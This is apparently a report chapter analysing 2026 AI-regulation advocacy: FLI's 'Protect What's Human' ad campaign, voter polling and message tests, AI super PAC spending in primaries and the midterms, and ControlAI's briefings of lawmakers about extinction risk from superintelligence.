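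## Advertising about children, workers and company accountability

The polls on state AI laws mostly reached legislators and journalists. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) began advertising directly to voters on television and online, with the slogan "Protect What's Human". Hardin (2026) reported in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that the campaign had a budget of up to $8 million and was starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. According to the local news site Cardinal & Pine (2026), FLI spent $1.2 million in North Carolina, hoping to persuade state lawmakers that time was running out to regulate AI.

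### Protect What's Human

The campaign opened with two 60-second advertisements, "Hands" and "Wisdom". In "Hands", which is about work, the narrator says that "our hands built America", that tools have always made people more capable without replacing them, and that machines can neither feel proud of their labour nor give a boy moral guidance. The published lines present work as a source of pride and don't mention wages or unemployment, so they give people with secure jobs a reason to care too. That may have been a sensible choice. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) found in a January survey that 47% of voters were not at all worried about AI taking their own job within two years.

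The ad "Wisdom" is about childhood. In *'Protect what's human'*, Combs quotes the narrator asking whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, mentors, coaches and first dates "that shaped us", and whether they will be able to think for themselves. The narrator says that machines cannot raise children and that "we should have a say". The children on screen ride bikes, read and play guitar. The ad presents this ordinary childhood as worth protecting and shows no tragedy.

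The campaign's tragic story came from Megan Garcia, who endorsed it. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, and she brought the first American lawsuit against an AI chatbot company over such a death. She later settled with Google and Character.AI. In the launch announcement, Garcia said that families, teachers and doctors should care for children, "not machines designed to get more clicks for money". She gave the campaign a real victim and a company motive to blame, both of which are missing from the published lines of the advertisements. Her son was also one of the two teenagers whom people kept bringing up in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups.

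Neither the published lines nor the announcement mentions extinction or superintelligence, although FLI had called for a prohibition on superintelligence about four months earlier. The closest mention is of "extreme large-scale risks", in the standard description of FLI at the end of the announcement.

Anthony Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, was less guarded. He told Cardinal & Pine that AI posed risks to individuals, families, society and "the human race as a whole", and that people had a year or two to get a handle on it. Many campaigns practise message discipline, which means keeping every spokesperson to the same wording and leaving out what tests badly. FLI may have done this in its ad scripts, but it did not in Aguirre's interviews.

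FLI had reasons besides polling to leave extinction out. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that its new allies, which included trade unions and a conservative think tank, didn't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. The states were also considering laws on safety, privacy, jobs and healthcare, so worried viewers could call their legislators about bills on those subjects. FLI was also paying for other kinds of AI safety content. It had funded 30 projects through a programme for online media and planned to spend $100,000 a month on it, which over a year would equal its advertising spending in North Carolina.

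FLI's interest in families also went beyond advertising. In March, Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with the institute on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI. The directive mainly targeted companion chatbots.

Aguirre's proposed remedy was broader than the subject of the advertisements. He wanted outside testing of AI systems before release, much as drug companies have to test new medicines. Such tests could check, for example, whether a chatbot increases suicidal thoughts. But "Hands" ends with "Protect what's human, regulate AI", so viewers didn't learn which rules FLI wanted.

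FLI has not said that a message test shaped the campaign, so any link is inferred. The best evidence for a link is that Trippenbach and colleagues published their ranking, with jobs first and children second, three months before FLI launched advertisements on those two themes. But the same test found that, on both themes, plain statements of the risk did better than stories, and FLI's scripts barely state a risk.

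The themes could also have come from FLI's work on the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The campaign group Ekō runs a petition for the declaration, and Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) dates the declaration's text to 28 January, before the advertisements began. FLI's poll on the declaration's principles, reported in Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), started ten days after the launch, too late to have shaped the first scripts.

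According to the launch announcement, large majorities in all five states strongly support regulating AI. FLI had presumably seen polling from those states, but the announcement gives no figures or source, and a scriptwriter would not have learned from a question about regulation that the advertisements should show hands. There is also no public evidence of whether the advertisements worked. FLI could have tested this by showing them first in randomly chosen towns, then surveying people there and elsewhere.

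### Victims, quotations and blame

Garcia's role in the campaign has some experimental support. In the experiment with 1,794 people that included an invented nerve-agent victim, the researchers described each danger, such as deepfakes or harmful chatbots, both through a single victim's story and through statistics. The victims' stories raised concern more than the statistics did.

Participants also found the victim stories more vivid. The researchers used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, and concluded that vividness explained the difference. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because they randomised which story people read but not how vivid people found it. They also measured only concern, not anger, which in Social Change Lab's British trial predicted willingness to act. A story in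 which a mother blames a company for her son's death might provoke more anger than one about a victim with nobody to blame.

Toscano and Stone, writing for the Institute for Family Studies, tested quotations from prominent people in a survey of almost 6,200 Americans. They removed the speakers' names and showed the quotations in random order.

| Speaker | Gist of the quotation | Voters who agreed |
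|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must develop moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against working people and for a powerful elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI will improve life by speeding up science | 38% |
| David Sacks, then White House AI adviser | The US must cut red tape so its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | AI may be civilisation's best creation, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% |

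Removing the names kept voters from judging the quotations by their feelings about a pope or a billionaire. But it also means the test can't show how the quotations would work in an advertisement, where viewers would see who was speaking. The Pope's statement was also the easiest to accept, because few people would say that engineers should lack moral discernment.

The gap between the top two is still useful to campaigners. The call for careful development did much better than Hawley's attack on AI, which won over fewer than half of voters. This fits FLI's claim that its campaign "isn't anti-tech, it's pro-human". Praise for AI had mixed results. More voters agreed than disagreed with Altman's hopes for science (38% to 18%), but they split almost evenly on Andreessen's claim of a moral duty (32% to 31%).

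*What the UK public thinks about AI*, a report on research by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, describes dial tests of five policy messages, in which participants turned a dial to rate each message from 0 to 100 as they listened. The best messages named who was responsible, what would happen to people and what should be done about it. Hopeful messages with no named actor or concrete plan did well at first but collapsed when people reflected on them, and they also divided people by party. Dial tests in general can therefore mislead, since a line can please people for the few seconds in which they rate it and then lose its appeal.

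There were only five messages, and they dealt with different policies, so something other than their structure may have raised the scores. A better test would take one successful message and remove the culprit, the consequence and the remedy one at a time.

"Hands" has only part of this structure. Viewers hear that machines might replace people, but the published lines name no company, and the only remedy is "regulate AI". In dial tests that summer, Engagious found that conservatives were less receptive to "more regulation" than to specific rules. FLI couldn't have known this in February, but the finding is a reason to doubt the slogan's effectiveness in Kentucky or Iowa, which have many conservatives.

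Ekō's petition is much closer to the British pattern. It names Elon Musk and Sam Altman, accuses them of treating the public as "test subjects", lists harms such as addicted children and higher energy bills, and asks for new laws. It also touches on the extinction argument, saying that AI should enrich humanity and "not wipe us out".

The British researchers found that only one of the framings they tested, reining in the power of tech billionaires, appealed to supporters of both the Green Party and the right-wing populist Reform UK. Even most Reform voters preferred it to a pro-business alternative. However, Ekō cites no such test, and campaigners attacked billionaires long before anyone tested messages about AI.

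### Making companies pay for harm to children

About 80% of voters in Toscano and Stone's survey wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children. Toscano and Stone also asked voters which of five kinds of harm should bring major financial penalties.

| Harm caused by an AI system | Voters who wanted major penalties |
|---|---|
| Persuading a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
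| Giving instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Going rogue and shutting down a power plant | 69% |
| Causing a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Giving a student incorrect study help | 43% |

When Trippenbach and colleagues asked people to choose between messages, those about extinction did far worse than those about children. But voters were almost equally willing to penalize a company for a rogue AI and for a teenager's suicide. Campaigns may therefore be able to raise extreme dangers by talking about company accountability, without opening with extinction. However, voters could approve of every penalty, so the figures don't show which harm they cared about most. Voters who want to fine a company after a disaster also may not want the state to inspect its models beforehand.

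Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment in which they gave each respondent one imaginary candidate, a Democrat or a Republican, who held one of three positions: making companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centres. Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about the other two positions, but Republicans in the states with larger samples disliked both.

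Each person was randomly assigned a candidate, so the comparison between positions is fair. But nobody cast a vote, and Toscano and Stone advise treating such answers with caution. Only the liability position mentioned children, so it is unclear whether voters liked the penalties or the mention of children. When considering their children's future, 38% of parents feared AI's effect on job prospects, compared with 51% who worried about health and 50% who worried about crime.

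Common Sense Media's petition against the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws shows how a child-safety campaign can serve a wider purpose. Its *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* lists supporters such as Mothers Against Media Addiction and Parents Together, alongside Encode, an AI policy group that had co-sponsored SB 1047. The ban would have blocked laws on both catastrophic risk and chatbots for children, so both kinds of group had reason to oppose it.

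Common Sense Media's own poll on the ban had mentioned protecting children online, but that doesn't show that polling led it to choose the theme, because a children's organisation talks about children whatever the poll results. Its proposed California ballot measure on children and AI doesn't show this either, and has no known public link to a message test. Among AI campaigners, only groups like FLI, which could have led with another theme, have a real choice about using this framing.

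### Election advertisements that left out AI

Unlike FLI, which wanted voters to think about AI, the super PACs in the 2026 elections wanted particular candidates to win, and their advertising mostly dealt with other subjects. The two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, each had one arm for each party. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists the Democratic arms as Leading the Future's Think Big and Public First's Jobs and Democracy, and the Republican arms as Leading the Future's American Mission and Public First's Defending Our Values. During the early primaries, both networks largely left AI out of their advertisements and emphasised immigration, Donald Trump and health care, according to Particle.news' *AI-Backed PACs Flood 2026 Primaries With Cash While Avoiding AI in Ads*.

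In Texas, for example, American Mission spent about $372,000 airing an advertisement that called Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, a "MAGA warrior" who "knows how to win a fight". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the advertisement came closest to mentioning AI in a line about Gober's support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination.

The obvious explanation is that AI policy has low salience with voters. A Republican primary voter may have strong views on immigration and none on federal preemption, so an advertisement about immigration wins more votes for the candidate who favours preemption. The networks' consultants may well have tested this, but neither network has published such a test. Gober's win gave Leading the Future a friendly nominee, but it didn't show that Texans agreed with the network about AI, because the advertisement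 hadn't promoted its position on AI.

Other groups urged candidates to talk about AI openly. The Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit that studies technology's effects on society, published a guide called *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*. It suggests telling voters that Americans "deserve a say" in how AI affects their work and wages, and that a handful of companies shouldn't set the country's course. FLI's advertisement used a similar phrase, "we should have a say", but such wording is too common in politics to suggest that either group copied the other.

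Advocates also polled voters in closely contested Senate races. AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* reports that 55% of these voters were more concerned about AI's risks and 19% were more excited about its growth. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, cited the polling to argue that voters wanted AI legislation now. The polling was meant to show support and did not establish whether AI would change anyone's vote.

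### The primary in New York

The two networks fought hardest in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, the state legislator Alex Bores, co-authored the RAISE Act. Sledge found that the networks spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, including $21.3 million (42%) to support or oppose Bores.

Other counts differ. Sataua reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million for him. Fortune (2026) put the support for him at $19 million, apparently because it included other super PACs that favour AI safety. By either count, Bores's side spent about twice as much as Leading the Future, but he lost to Micah Lasher, who received 39% of the vote.

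Neither network can conclude much from the result. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan notes, so people who wanted stricter AI rules had another candidate to vote for. Leading the Future didn't celebrate publicly, and Calvin, a supporter of AI safety laws, took its silence as a sign that it knew it hadn't caused the defeat (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). It could also have stayed silent for other reasons, such as not wanting to offend the winner.

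In his victory speech, Lasher told the companies behind both networks, Leading the Future and Public First, that he wouldn't take his cues from them on "protecting our kids, our jobs, our environment". Children and jobs had topped the American ranking of messages, and environmental harm had topped the British one. Lasher could have chosen these themes without seeing any test, since politicians have long promised to protect children and jobs. But he used them against both networks, and a donor who pays for research into good framings can't stop other people from using them.

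Bores later said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). He was probably right about the attention, though as a losing candidate he had reason to look for something positive. The race drew more than $40 million in outside money of all kinds, more than any other House primary that year, and reporters could hardly cover it without explaining why AI companies cared about it.

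In Utah the same week, Doug Fiefia, the Republican whose AI bill the White House had tried to stop, won a state Senate race. Fiefia had attacked AI super PACs and wealthy technology donors throughout the campaign. One victory doesn't show that the attacks helped, but they evidently didn't prevent it. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) concluded that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

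### Polls against the industry's money

By autumn, Guardrails Action, which campaigns to hold AI companies accountable, had surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, three states with close Senate races. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* that three quarters were less likely to vote for a candidate who had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC. A quarter said they would switch parties for a candidate who took a strong stance against AI companies and data centres.

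These numbers are much too high to take at face value. Super PACs can't legally donate to candidates. They buy their own advertising, which a candidate may not want and can't stop, so voters may have pictured candidates accepting money, which is worse than what was happening. Respondents also learned from the question where the money came from, which people watching an advertisement about immigration would rarely notice. A quarter said they would switch parties, but if that many voters meant it, candidates across the country would have made the issue central to their campaigns.

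The campaign still made good use of the poll. Charles Blaettler, political director of an allied PAC, said that AI super PACs were more toxic to voters than Wall Street, cryptocurrency or AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group. Less than four weeks before the election, Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) put the comparison with AIPAC in its headline and quoted a warning that candidates would seek the industry's support "at their own peril". Most polls in earlier fights had encouraged politicians to back a bill, but the campaign used this one to try to make them afraid of accepting the industry's support.

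The tactic is awkward for the safety side, because Public First is an AI super PAC network too. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Voters who have learned to distrust AI money have little reason to make an exception for the AI company that wants more rules, and Lasher did not make one either.

### The retreat before November

The industry's networks pulled back in the general election. When Sledge analysed AI super PACs' direct spending in late October, only 5% had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, although it had reported $34 million in cash. It ended up spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The 5% figure depends on which races forecasters considered close and excludes the last days before the vote.

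It may also miss some of the money. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleged that this broke disclosure rules.

Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of the advocacy group Public Citizen said the companies had underestimated how much people hated the expansion of data centres. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

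But a network that did not care about public opinion might also have spent its money in safe seats. Leading the Future followed the model of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spreads modest sums across races that its preferred candidates are going to win anyway. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that this rewards loyal politicians and improves the group's record. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and its spokesman could still advertise a success rate of about 92%. A super PAC's overall win rate is therefore very weak evidence about its advertising.

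### The November results

In the closest races, most of the Republicans supported by either AI network lost. Four contests show how hard it is to attribute wins or losses to the advertising.

| Race | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R), $4.8 million | – | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | Pete Ricketts (R), $274,000 | Ricketts |
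| Florida, 25th House district | Jared Moskowitz (D), $260,000 | Scott Singer (R), $857,000 | Moskowitz |
| Montana, 1st House district | Aaron Flint (R), $590,000 | – | Sam Forstag (D) |

In these races, party predicted the result better than AI policy did. The networks supported four Republicans, of whom three lost, and one Democrat, who won. In Florida they took opposite sides. Public First spent more than three times as much as Leading the Future and its candidate lost, but the winner, Moskowitz, was a sitting congressman in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. In Nebraska, Public First spent $274,000 and the cryptocurrency industry spent $13.5 million against Ricketts's opponent, so Ricketts's victory can't reasonably be credited to Public First's spending.

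The South Carolina race is better evidence that AI money can hurt the candidate it supports, because Andrews made an issue of it. She called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%. The industry had spent more on that opponent than on any other candidate in a competitive general-election race. The nickname may have helped, but a national swing towards Democrats could have produced that margin by itself, and no published test compares voters who heard the nickname with voters who didn't.

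The wider pattern doesn't settle the matter either. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side with cryptocurrency or AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had a declared winner by the next morning. Most of that money came from cryptocurrency, and donors with no part in the AI fight also did badly. Gioino (2026), in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’*, describes defeats for Elon Musk's choice in Texas and for two billionaires who ran for office. Voters may have been punishing AI companies, rich donors in general or Republicans.

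Public First called the night's results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Most of the Republican candidates it backed also lost. Its explanation would be more convincing if candidates who wanted AI rules had done noticeably better than others in their party.

Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape key races. This fits the British trial in which environmental harm was the strongest theme, and Engagious's advice to mention data centres early. But the measures did not address how companies test their models.

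## Campaigns that warn of extinction whatever the tests say

ControlAI leads with the extinction risk from superintelligence, even though extinction came last in both the American ranking of messages and the British trial. Its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, opens with experts' view that this risk is on a par with nuclear war. Moss and Sleegers had warned in 2023, before those tests, that such comparisons might provoke a backlash. Opposing data centres would be an easy cause for a group that wanted to slow AI down. ControlAI does not support moratoriums on building them, because they would do nothing about the extinction risk.

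### Awareness or persuasion

ControlAI's strategy comes from Gabriel Alfour, who thinks most of the movement is working on the wrong problem. *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (Alfour, 2026) divides advocacy into four steps: getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them to care and getting them to act. Other groups worry about persuasion, so they soften the message to seem respectable. Alfour skips that step, which he considers the easiest because people already want to stay alive. In his experience, most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligence or extinction risk.

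The "spectre" of the title is the movement's habit of finding good reasons not to mention extinction. Among people worried about AI, a donor can fund Anthropic, an engineer can test models for dangerous abilities, and a policy expert can join a think tank that avoids the subject. Alfour accepts that each choice is defensible by itself, but thinks together they left the public uninformed for ten years while the companies got a head start.

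In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour also argue that even after people start to care, officials would be under constant pressure to settle for less than an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), because a ban would require countries to give up economic and military advantages. They think people who vaguely dislike AI would accept weak rules that leave superintelligence untouched, and only those who understand that their survival is at stake would hold out for a ban. Trippenbach and colleagues hope instead that anger about chatbots will lead to rules that also reduce larger dangers.

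Softening the warning may also damage credibility. Miotti and colleagues say that politicians are unimpressed when an expert signs one statement about extinction and then goes back to talking about other things, because they expect someone who fears for everyone's life to behave differently. Message tests are poorly suited to detecting this damage because they measure how people respond to a sentence, not what they conclude after watching the experts for several years.

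The claim that lawmakers had never been told about the danger is only partly true. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath discuss 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus held in May and June 2023, well before ControlAI started in Washington. The awareness that ControlAI wants to spread was also not always enough to make a lawmaker support a law. When ControlAI began its British campaign, the US congressman Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction risk, according to a later evaluation. Yet in Politico's 2024 article *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, Lieu said that being scared of advanced models was not enough to legislate on, and that he needed to know what specific harm a law would stop.

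The same article reports that more lawmakers were doubting the danger after months of lobbying by IBM and its allies. This is a problem for Miotti and colleagues' belief that extinction is an unusually easy issue because almost nobody wants to die. Opponents only have to argue that extinction is unlikely.

### From a briefing to a signature

ControlAI calls its strategy the Direct Institutional Plan. Staff email lawmakers, brief those who agree to meet, and then ask them to support a public statement. Each supporter makes the next lawmaker less afraid of looking eccentric. Once the list of supporters was growing, ControlAI also began counting speeches, articles and interviews in which a lawmaker it had briefed mentions extinction risk or preventing superintelligence, which is a more demanding result. Miotti and colleagues put the British total at 21.

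The British statement is milder than the strategy behind it. lgonza gives the full text in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The statement cites Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company leaders who have called extinction risk a global priority. It says that specialised AI helps science and medicine but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends with a call for the government to deliver the binding regulation it promised for the most powerful systems, and does not call for a ban.

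A lawmaker could therefore sign without believing that AI is likely to kill everyone. People had told ControlAI that no politician would associate themselves with the word "extinction", and the signatures are good evidence against that claim. They are much weaker evidence that politicians support prohibiting superintelligence.

### The record

ControlAI started contacting British lawmakers in December 2024 with no connections in Parliament. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by mid-May 2025 its policy adviser had briefed more than 70, and one in three of them had signed on to the campaign. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates, on extinction risk and on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence. By 5 May, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and had 125 supporters. Of these, 93 were in Westminster,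 split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 were in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

lgonza reports that briefings succeeded 48.5% of the time. This is lower than the nearly 80% implied by 125 signatures from 160 meetings because it leaves out politicians who signed by email or before their meeting began. At the reported rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so more than 40 lawmakers must have signed without being won over by a briefing. The rate also seems to have risen. If it was one in three for the first 70 lawmakers, it must have been about 60% for the rest, unless some of the first group signed later. A better briefing, the growing list of names or the news could explain the rise.

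On 18 March 2026, a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. Alex Sobel, an MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the group's input. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency and require a report on possible causes of such an emergency, including superintelligence. The Commons had not considered it by early May. The public tends to like limited measures such as an emergency shutdown power, as AIPI later found when it asked Americans about an off switch.

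Sobel's next proposal was much closer to what ControlAI wants. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's ban on superintelligence. The government said this was not the right approach. The number is impressive given that 93 had signed the milder text by May, although it isn't clear how many signed both.

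ControlAI had spent most of its effort on backbenchers, who can't make government policy. lgonza counted 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

In Canada, ControlAI relied on one employee, the AI researcher Samuel Buteau, who held his first meeting in July 2025. Buteau, writing as Ishual (2026), reports in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* that he had briefed more than 135 of Canada's roughly 430 federal lawmakers by late November 2026, and that more than 40 publicly supported a statement released in June. Parliamentary committees also held hearings on AI risk. ControlAI credits its own work for the hearings, but *The remarkable story of AIGS Canada* describes another group that was already educating officials in Ottawa when ControlAI arrived.

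The German work, also done by one employee, has produced fewer published results. By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 100 lawmakers in Germany and Canada, up from about 50 two months earlier, according to its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026).

In the United States, the group had met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices by the spring. A bill to ban superintelligence followed in September, but by then Congress had other reasons to be interested. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) links lawmakers' calls for new rules to a public warning from an Anthropic researcher. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes a letter from Senator Josh Hawley asking OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face hack. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) points out that most of the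 proposed bills were also far more modest than a ban.

### Compared with eight other campaigns

lgonza and a co-author tried to establish whether 125 signatures in 16 months is a lot. They picked eight British campaigns that differed in method, size and subject, then compared how quickly each had recruited supporters and with how many staff. They concluded that ControlAI was at or near the top for speed, and that it had fewer resources and advantages than the others.

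Only three of the eight collected individual commitments from national lawmakers in a way that makes a yearly rate meaningful. The others counted things such as voters' pledges, local councillors or members recruited over decades. The conclusion also looks different if we count only MPs, the lawmakers who matter most for passing a law.

| Campaign | Signatures | Time | All lawmakers per year | MPs per year |
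|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 1 year | 87 | 87 |
| ControlAI | 125, about 46 of them MPs | 16 months | 94 | 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246, of them 192 MPs | 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |

By this measure, ControlAI recruited MPs about as fast as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the other two. Averages over several years also favour new campaigns, because they approach the most sympathetic lawmakers first. But ControlAI had only about three people working on Parliament, while the Big Ask had 10 to 20, plus 200,000 people from the public writing letters. Politicians also already knew about climate change and Europe, whereas hardly any had heard of superintelligence in 2024.

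The evaluation is not independent. Its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on the draft. The authors disclose this and invite criticism.

Their comparison also can't show whether lawmakers responded to the warning about extinction or to persistent emails and a free briefing, because none of the eight campaigns was about AI. ControlAI's own history suggests that its campaign method mattered. After short campaigns on several subjects, including deepfakes, it raised money to concentrate on superintelligence and extinction. Alfour says the results were unclear while it used traditional methods and improved noticeably once it adopted the Direct Institutional Plan. The subject didn't change, so the improvement probably came more from the new method than from the choice of extinction.

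Some readers of Alfour's post were unconvinced by the signatures. One counted 35 MPs on the list at the time, looked up five at random, and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. The reader also noted that 33 MPs had signed a different parliamentary motion about AI that February. Alfour replied that he meant the post to show that experts had been wrong about what politicians would tolerate. Thirty-five MPs are enough to prove that, but not his larger claim that groups with softer messages are wasting their time.

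### Learning from the audience

ControlAI revises its briefings for lawmakers based on how they react. García Martínez recommends keeping 80% of a briefing the same and using the other 20% to try new arguments and examples, then revising it according to what works. Lawmakers tend to be polite, so García Martínez trusts compliments less than actions such as signing the statement, introducing a colleague or offering to host an event. Miotti says the briefing improves every week from feedback and the whole organisation adopts each change.

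These are direct statements that audience reactions shaped a campaign's wording, so they document the use of feedback, though not of a formal message test. No comparison group hears the old version, and an adviser tired of one argument may present a new one with more energy.

ControlAI seems to have learned much the same lesson from the feedback as from the surveys. García Martínez advises against simply telling a lawmaker that AI poses an extinction risk, because the lawmaker will ask how, and an unknown campaigner has little authority to answer. It works better to hand over the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and let the lawmaker read the signatories' names. The campaigner then explains the risk, starting with the idea that companies grow AI systems from data and don't fully understand the result. The signatories include Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, whose warnings had failed with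 American conservatives in Engagious's first dial tests. García Martínez has met the same suspicion that company bosses are hyping their products, and responds by pointing to scientists and to employees who gave up money to speak out.

ControlAI also uses polls to show public support. It worked with YouGov on a survey in which 87% of Britons favoured making developers prove their systems are safe before release. García Martínez shows such figures to lawmakers, some of whom care about them more than others.

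Campaigns also give figures to volunteers. Amadori says ControlAI is setting up groups around the United States to brief their own representatives. Torres offers volunteers a one-page *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, made with resources from ControlAI and PauseAI, that lists statistics to mention. One is that 97% of Americans agree AI needs rules. Another is "64% support", printed beside a request to prohibit superintelligence through national security agencies. This figure apparently comes from the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, but more than half of that 64% only wanted confirmation of safety first, and the question didn't mention national security agencies.

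The sheet recommends trying new arguments on lawmakers' staff, who are franker than their bosses, but warns against reading too much into a few early reactions. It also tells volunteers not to lead with doom or change the message for each audience. ControlAI therefore follows the part of message discipline that calls for consistent wording, but rejects the practice of leaving out what tests badly.

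With a budget of $50 million a year, Miotti and colleagues would test advertising more formally. They would run A/B tests, which show different versions of an advertisement to different people, and revise the campaign about every two weeks. ControlAI is willing to use test results to change how it talks about extinction, but it would keep talking about extinction whatever the results were. Miotti and colleagues count it as a failure if staff spend time promoting other topics, such as job loss, even though jobs ranked first in the American message test.

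### Books and sponsored videos

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for over two decades, is at least as blunt. Its best-known figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI has drafted a treaty that reflects this view, and its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, testified at the Canadian hearings.

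Miotti and colleagues admire the book but point out that nobody can publish one every week. A reader of Alfour's post raised a bigger problem. Many important people had apparently read the book, so they had given the argument their attention and had the information, yet little had changed. That suggests persuasion is harder than Alfour thinks. However, the reader was writing only a few months after publication, and politicians who believe a warning may still take a long time to find a law they can pass.

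Online video reaches people who would never open such a book. ControlAI's YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views across 2025 and early 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One of the collaborations presented the risk of extinction in the usual style of videos competing for clicks, with the title "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

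These numbers show that ControlAI can buy attention, but they don't measure how many viewers believed the warning or how many would have watched the same channel's video on another subject. In Manifund's *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators*, the French AI safety centre CeSIA proposed the cheaper approach of giving creators expert advice on their scripts without paying for sponsorship. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* describes a training programme whose participants made more than 260 pieces in eight weeks and reached an estimated 7 million views. About 60% of the participants later won funding or contracts from groups that included ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and Seismic, so groups that disagree about the message are recruiting from the same pool of communicators.

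### Signatures and surveys

ControlAI's signatures and the surveys in which extinction came last measure different things, although their results seem to conflict. The American test used single sentences, while a briefing lasts up to 45 minutes and lets the adviser answer objections and explain how the danger would arise. Advertising also takes repetition. Miotti and colleagues expect that an average person must see a message at least 7 to 10 times to remember it, and neither survey measured the effect of repeated exposure.

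Getting a lawmaker's signature also takes a different kind of effort from building a mass movement. About 50,000 people in Britain are on ControlAI's mailing list. They have sent politicians over 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates produced 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Briefings produced roughly one for every two meetings. Most of ControlAI's success in Parliament is therefore little evidence of whether a warning of extinction can mobilise the public. Across Britain and the United States, about 30,000 people had sent 200,000 messages by spring 2026, an average of nearly seven each. This small, committed group might be exactly what ControlAI needs, but its existence is consistent with the surveys.

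The lawmakers who agree to a briefing are not typical either. ControlAI wrote to every British lawmaker but by May 2026 had met fewer than one in eight. Those who accepted were probably more curious or worried about AI than those who ignored the emails. Canada is a better test because Buteau had briefed nearly a third of the federal parliament. Public supporters there amounted to about 30% of the lawmakers briefed, compared with 48.5% in Britain. This could mean that less interested lawmakers are harder to win over, but the Canadian campaign also asks for more, since it seeks to prohibit superintelligence.

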